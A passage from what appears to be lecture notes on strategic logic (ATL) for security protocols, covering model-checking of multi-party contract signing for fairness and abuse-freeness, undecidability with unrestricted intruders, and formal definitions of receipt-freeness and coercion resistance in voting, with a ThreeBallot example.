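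Even so, MOCHA found an attack on their published example with three signers. Signer 1 obtains an abort but continues with the protocol, and signer 3 then does the same. Signer 2 sends a signature, never receives signer 3's, and turns to T. Signer 2's received messages prove that signer 1 cheated but not that signer 3 did, so T lets the abort stand. The fault was that signer 1's last message to signer 2 left out a recent promise from signer 3, although the order of messages was correct. Once signer 1 has to forward that promise, T can see that both cheated, and the protocol passes the check.

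| Protocol | Signers | Result in MOCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Baum-Waidner and Waidner | 2 to 5 | no flaw found |
| Garay and MacKenzie | 3 | fair, but open to abuse (see below) |
| Garay and MacKenzie | 4 | unfair |
| Garay and MacKenzie, revised | 3 and 4 | no flaw found; unfair for 5 by a later proof |
| Mukhamedov and Ryan | 2 to 5 | no flaw found |
| Mauw and colleagues, published example | 3 | unfair; fair after the repair |
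| Protocols of the same family designed by Zhang and colleagues | 3 and 4 | no flaw found |

These results cover one signing session at a time. Chadha and colleagues also assumed that nobody can listen in on the channels. They note that a known attack on a related two-party protocol would work here if a cheat could overhear an honest signer's exchange with T. Other researchers have found unfairness in two-party protocols when several sessions run at once.

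### The power to choose the outcome

Suppose Alice wants to sell her house to Charlie. She starts signing a contract with Bob and shows Charlie that she can close that deal whenever she likes. Charlie raises his offer, and Alice backs out of the deal with Bob. In *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie call a protocol abuse-free if nobody can ever prove to an outsider that they can choose whether the contract becomes valid.

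Kremer and Raskin (2002), in *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing*, expressed this idea in ATL. With *proof* for "Alice can convince Charlie that Bob is taking part", the formula in the lecture slides is

> ¬⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F (*proof* ∧ ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F *b* ∧ ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F (*aborted* ∧ ¬⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F *a*)).

Alice must have no strategy for reaching a state where she has her proof, can get Bob's signature, and can abort so that Bob can never get her signature.

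Searching for a bad run cannot replace checking this formula. A run in which both people sign is fine, and so is one that ends without a contract. The harm is that Alice has both options at the same moment, and a single run shows at most one of them.

If *proof* is dropped from the requirement, it becomes balance, which says roughly that no signer ever has full control, in Wang's sense, over whether the contract goes through. Chadha and other colleagues proved in 2004 that no protocol can provide balance if a signer is "optimistic", meaning willing to wait a while before contacting T, because the other signer will at some point have the power to decide the outcome. A designer can't take this power away from Alice, but can try to stop her from proving to Charlie that she has it.

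The Garay–MacKenzie protocol fails to do so with three signers. Signers 1 and 2 collude against signer 3, who has sent both of them a promise. Signer 2 asks T to abort. Signer 1 then asks T to complete the contract, and T refuses with a signed statement that includes a list of everyone who has received an abort (signers 1 and 2).

That list proves to Charlie that signer 3 has started to sign. The protocol never lets signer 1 ask for an abort, so signer 1 can only have got onto the list by asking for completion, and T considers such a request only if it contains a genuine promise from signer 3. Meanwhile, the two cheats can still abort by quitting or get the contract by continuing. Leaving the list out of T's reply fixes the flaw.

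Whether MOCHA detects this depends on who belongs to the coalition. An honest signer 3 who may contact T at any moment could spoil the plan, so signers 1 and 2 can't force both outcomes and the formula holds. To model a patient signer, Chadha and colleagues added a player who decides when signer 3's waiting time runs out, and put this player in the coalition with signers 1 and 2. The formula then failed with a waiting time of only three steps. The coalition has to include the timer because the protocol doesn't require signer 3 to be patient, and this patience is an assumption about how people behave.

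*Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols* points out that Kremer and Raskin's method for checking such exchanges models neither incentives nor rationality. The method therefore errs on the side of caution, but it can't distinguish a lucrative abuse from one that nobody would bother with.

### Attackers who can send any message

In the MOCHA models, the researchers list in advance what a dishonest participant might send. Kähler and colleagues remove this limit. Their intruder can read and send messages on the ordinary network and build any message from the pieces it knows, but it can't break encryption. The intruder can therefore choose from infinitely many messages at each step, while each honest participant still goes through a finite number of steps.

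Without further restrictions, no algorithm can check every such protocol, even for a formula as simple as ⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩F *ok*. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether there is a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, in which the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words joined together. No algorithm can decide this for every list. Kähler and colleagues turn each list into a protocol in which the intruder can force *ok* exactly when such a sequence exists.

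The construction requires an honest participant who may ignore a message even though it fits the protocol. Checking is also undecidable when dishonest participants can send messages to honest ones over a channel where another player schedules the deliveries. Real protocols rarely need either feature. Without them, checking is decidable for a class of formulas that includes all of Kremer and Raskin's formulas for fairness, timeliness, balance and abuse-freeness. In this class, the intruder's abilities must appear with the opposite sign to everyone else's. Fairness qualifies because its formula negates an ability of the intruder and, within that negation, negates one of Alice's. Alice's ability is therefore negated twice and counts as positive.

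For formulas that assert an attack, such as "the protocol is unfair", the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. Roughly, the evidence for an attack may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. Kähler and colleagues show that researchers don't have to guess in advance which messages a cheat will send, but the worst case of the problem is far beyond what MOCHA handles.

### Proving how one voted

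In an election, a coercer wants evidence of how people voted. A voting system is receipt-free if voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to, for instance because someone has offered to pay them. Coercion resistance is broader and requires that voters can vote as they like while appearing to obey a coercer, who may also tell them to abstain, vote at random or hand over their secret keys.

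Tabatabaei, Jamroga and Ryan, in *Expressing Receipt-Freeness and Coercion-Resistance in Logics of Strategic Ability*, collected informal definitions from seven papers on voting and translated them into ATL*. Let vᵢ mean "the voter has voted for candidate i", and let K φ mean "the coercer knows φ", that is, φ is true in every state that the coercer can't tell apart from the actual one. Strategies have to be uniform. One version of receipt-freeness is then

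> ¬⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F (vᵢ ∧ K vᵢ), for every candidate i.

The voter has no strategy that guarantees the coercer will know the vote. A system that lets people photograph their completed ballots and send the picture to anyone violates this requirement.

Other definitions assume that the coercer helps, which gives ¬⟨⟨coercer, voter⟩⟩F (vᵢ ∧ K vᵢ). A system might satisfy the voter-only definition and fail this one if the voter's evidence is useless until the coercer does something, such as looking up a number on a public list, because the voter alone can't force the coercer to look. A designer who wants to stop vote buying should use the joint definition, because a buyer will look.

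Even this version can hold when an election official sees the votes and might tell the coercer, just as the bribed guard could let Frank escape. It covers bribed officials only if the coalition includes them.

A coercer may also need to know less than the full vote. Someone who only wants to keep candidate j out of office just needs to know that the voter did not choose j. Tabatabaei and colleagues give a stricter formula for this, which requires that the coercer and the voter together cannot force a state where the coercer can rule out any candidate the voter didn't choose.

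Preventing forced abstention requires that the voter and the coercer have no joint strategy by which the voter never votes and the coercer always knows it. This requirement is hard to meet in any election where bystanders can see who enters the polling station.

### Counter-strategies and the order of choices

Many cryptographers define coercion resistance by what the voter can do. In the definition of Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt (2010), the voter has a counter-strategy that achieves the voter's own goal, while the coercer can't tell whether the voter is using it or obeying. If the voter wants candidate i and the coercer has demanded j, Tabatabaei and colleagues write this as

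> ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F (vᵢ ∧ G ¬K ¬vⱼ).

The voter can vote for i in a way that never lets the coercer rule out a vote for j. This is a positive statement of ability, and it doesn't follow from the coercer's inability to find out the vote.

To see why, suppose a voter leaves the polling station with two sealed envelopes. One contains evidence of the real vote, and the other a decoy that shows the vote the coercer demanded. The voter puts one in each coat pocket, and the coercer, without knowing which is which, picks a pocket and opens the envelope. This is TWO DOORS again:

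- The coercer has no strategy that is certain to reveal the vote, because the decoy may be in whichever pocket the coercer picks.
- For each pocket the coercer might pick, the voter has a way of placing the envelopes that hides the vote.
- The voter has no single way of placing them that hides the vote whichever pocket the coercer picks.

The first two statements are equivalent, and a voter who relies on them needs luck. The sentence "whatever the coercer does, the voter has a counter-strategy" can mean either the second statement, which is true here, or the stronger claim that the third statement negates.

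The cryptographic definition lies in between. The coercer gives instructions before the vote, so the counter-strategy may depend on them. If the coercer announces "I will open the left pocket", the voter can put the decoy there. But the counter-strategy can't depend on what the coercer later does in secret. In a model that includes the instructions, one can write

> ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (*told to vote for j* → ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F (vᵢ ∧ G ¬K ¬vⱼ)).

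The negative requirement can also fail when the voter does have a strategy for resisting coercion. In the voting system Prêt à Voter, each ballot lists the candidates in a random order. A coercer who wants to make someone vote at random can tell them to put their cross in the top position, and may be able to check this afterwards. If so, the coercer and the voter together can force a state where the coercer knows that the voter obeyed, which violates the negative requirement. The voter can still counter this by asking for new ballots until the preferred candidate is at the top. With ten candidates, this takes ten ballots on average. Tabatabaei and colleagues call this strategy tedious, and a voter in a hurry may not manage it.

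The counter-strategy formula also has a weakness, because it requires the strategy to work whatever the other voters do. Suppose there are two candidates, i and j, and officials publish the totals. The coercer demands a vote for j, but the voter and everyone else vote for i. The coercer sees that j got no votes and knows that the voter disobeyed. Because this outcome is always possible, the formula fails in every such election, however good the voting system is. Yet if there are 100 other voters and each tosses a fair coin, the chance that they all vote for i is about 1 in 10³⁰. The negative version of receipt-freeness can hold despite such accidents, since nobody can force the other voters to agree. It could also hold if the accidents were likely, so neither formula can replace an estimate of probability. Küsters and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how well the coercer can distinguish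 obedience from the counter-strategy.

Tabatabaei and colleagues did not check any voting system against their formulas, and left the algorithms for doing so to later work. Algorithms that assume full information are of little use for such checks, because a coercer who could see the whole state would know every vote. This makes the checks harder than those in MOCHA.

### How much the coercer learns

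An agent either knows a fact or doesn't, so a requirement that the coercer not know a vote can hold even when the coercer has learned something useful. Tabatabaei and Jamroga (2023), in *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret*, consider a ballot with two proposals, A and B, which can be answered in four ways. If the coercer learns only that the voter gave the same answer to both, the formula for "the coercer knows neither answer" is still true, even though two of the four possibilities have been ruled out.

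They therefore add an operator to ATL that counts possibilities. If the coercer considers m combinations of answers possible, the uncertainty is log₂ m bits, a quantity known as the Hartley measure. Four combinations give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The requirement becomes

> ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F (*voted* ∧ *the coercer's uncertainty about A and B is at least 2 bits*).

ATL with a knowledge operator can express everything this logic can, but some formulas become exponentially longer. Checking formulas of this logic is no harder than checking those of ATL with knowledge, in terms of complexity classes. The logic's measure of uncertainty ignores how likely each possibility is, so a coercer who is 99% sure of one combination but can't exclude the other three still counts as having 2 bits of uncertainty. Tabatabaei and Jamroga chose this measure because the models contain no probabilities.

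They apply it to ThreeBallot, a paper voting system by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest. Each voter gets three ballots, each with one space for every proposal. The voter marks a proposal's space on two ballots to vote for it, or on only one to vote against it. The voter keeps a copy of one ballot as a receipt. Officials then publish all the ballots without names, so the voter can check that the copied ballot is among them. Tabatabaei and Jamroga work out which votes the coercer may still consider possible, depending on how the voter marked the ballots and which one they copied.

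In a small example, two voters each cast three ballots. Each ballot is shown as two circles, the first for A and the second for B, and a circle is filled if the voter marked that space. The coerced voter is for A and against B, and casts ●○, ○○ and ●●. The other voter is against both, and casts ●●, ○○ and ○○. The coercer sees all six ballots and the coerced voter's receipt, and looks for ways to divide the six into two valid sets of three.

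| Receipt | Votes that fit | Coercer's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ●○ | for A and against B | 0 bits |
| ○○ | for A and against B, or against both | 1 bit |
| ●● | for A and against B, or against both | 1 bit |

The totals alone show that both people voted against B and that one of them voted for A, so any receipt can leave at most 1 bit of uncertainty about a vote. Two of the receipts reveal nothing beyond the totals, while the third proves the whole vote.

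But the voter can't be certain in advance that ●○ will prove the vote. If the other voter had cast ●○, ○● and ○○, which is also a vote against both, the same receipt would fit two different votes. Keeping ●○ is therefore not a strategy that guarantees the coercer will know the vote, so it doesn't refute the negative version of receipt-freeness. A vote buyer might still pay for that receipt, because it sometimes proves the vote.
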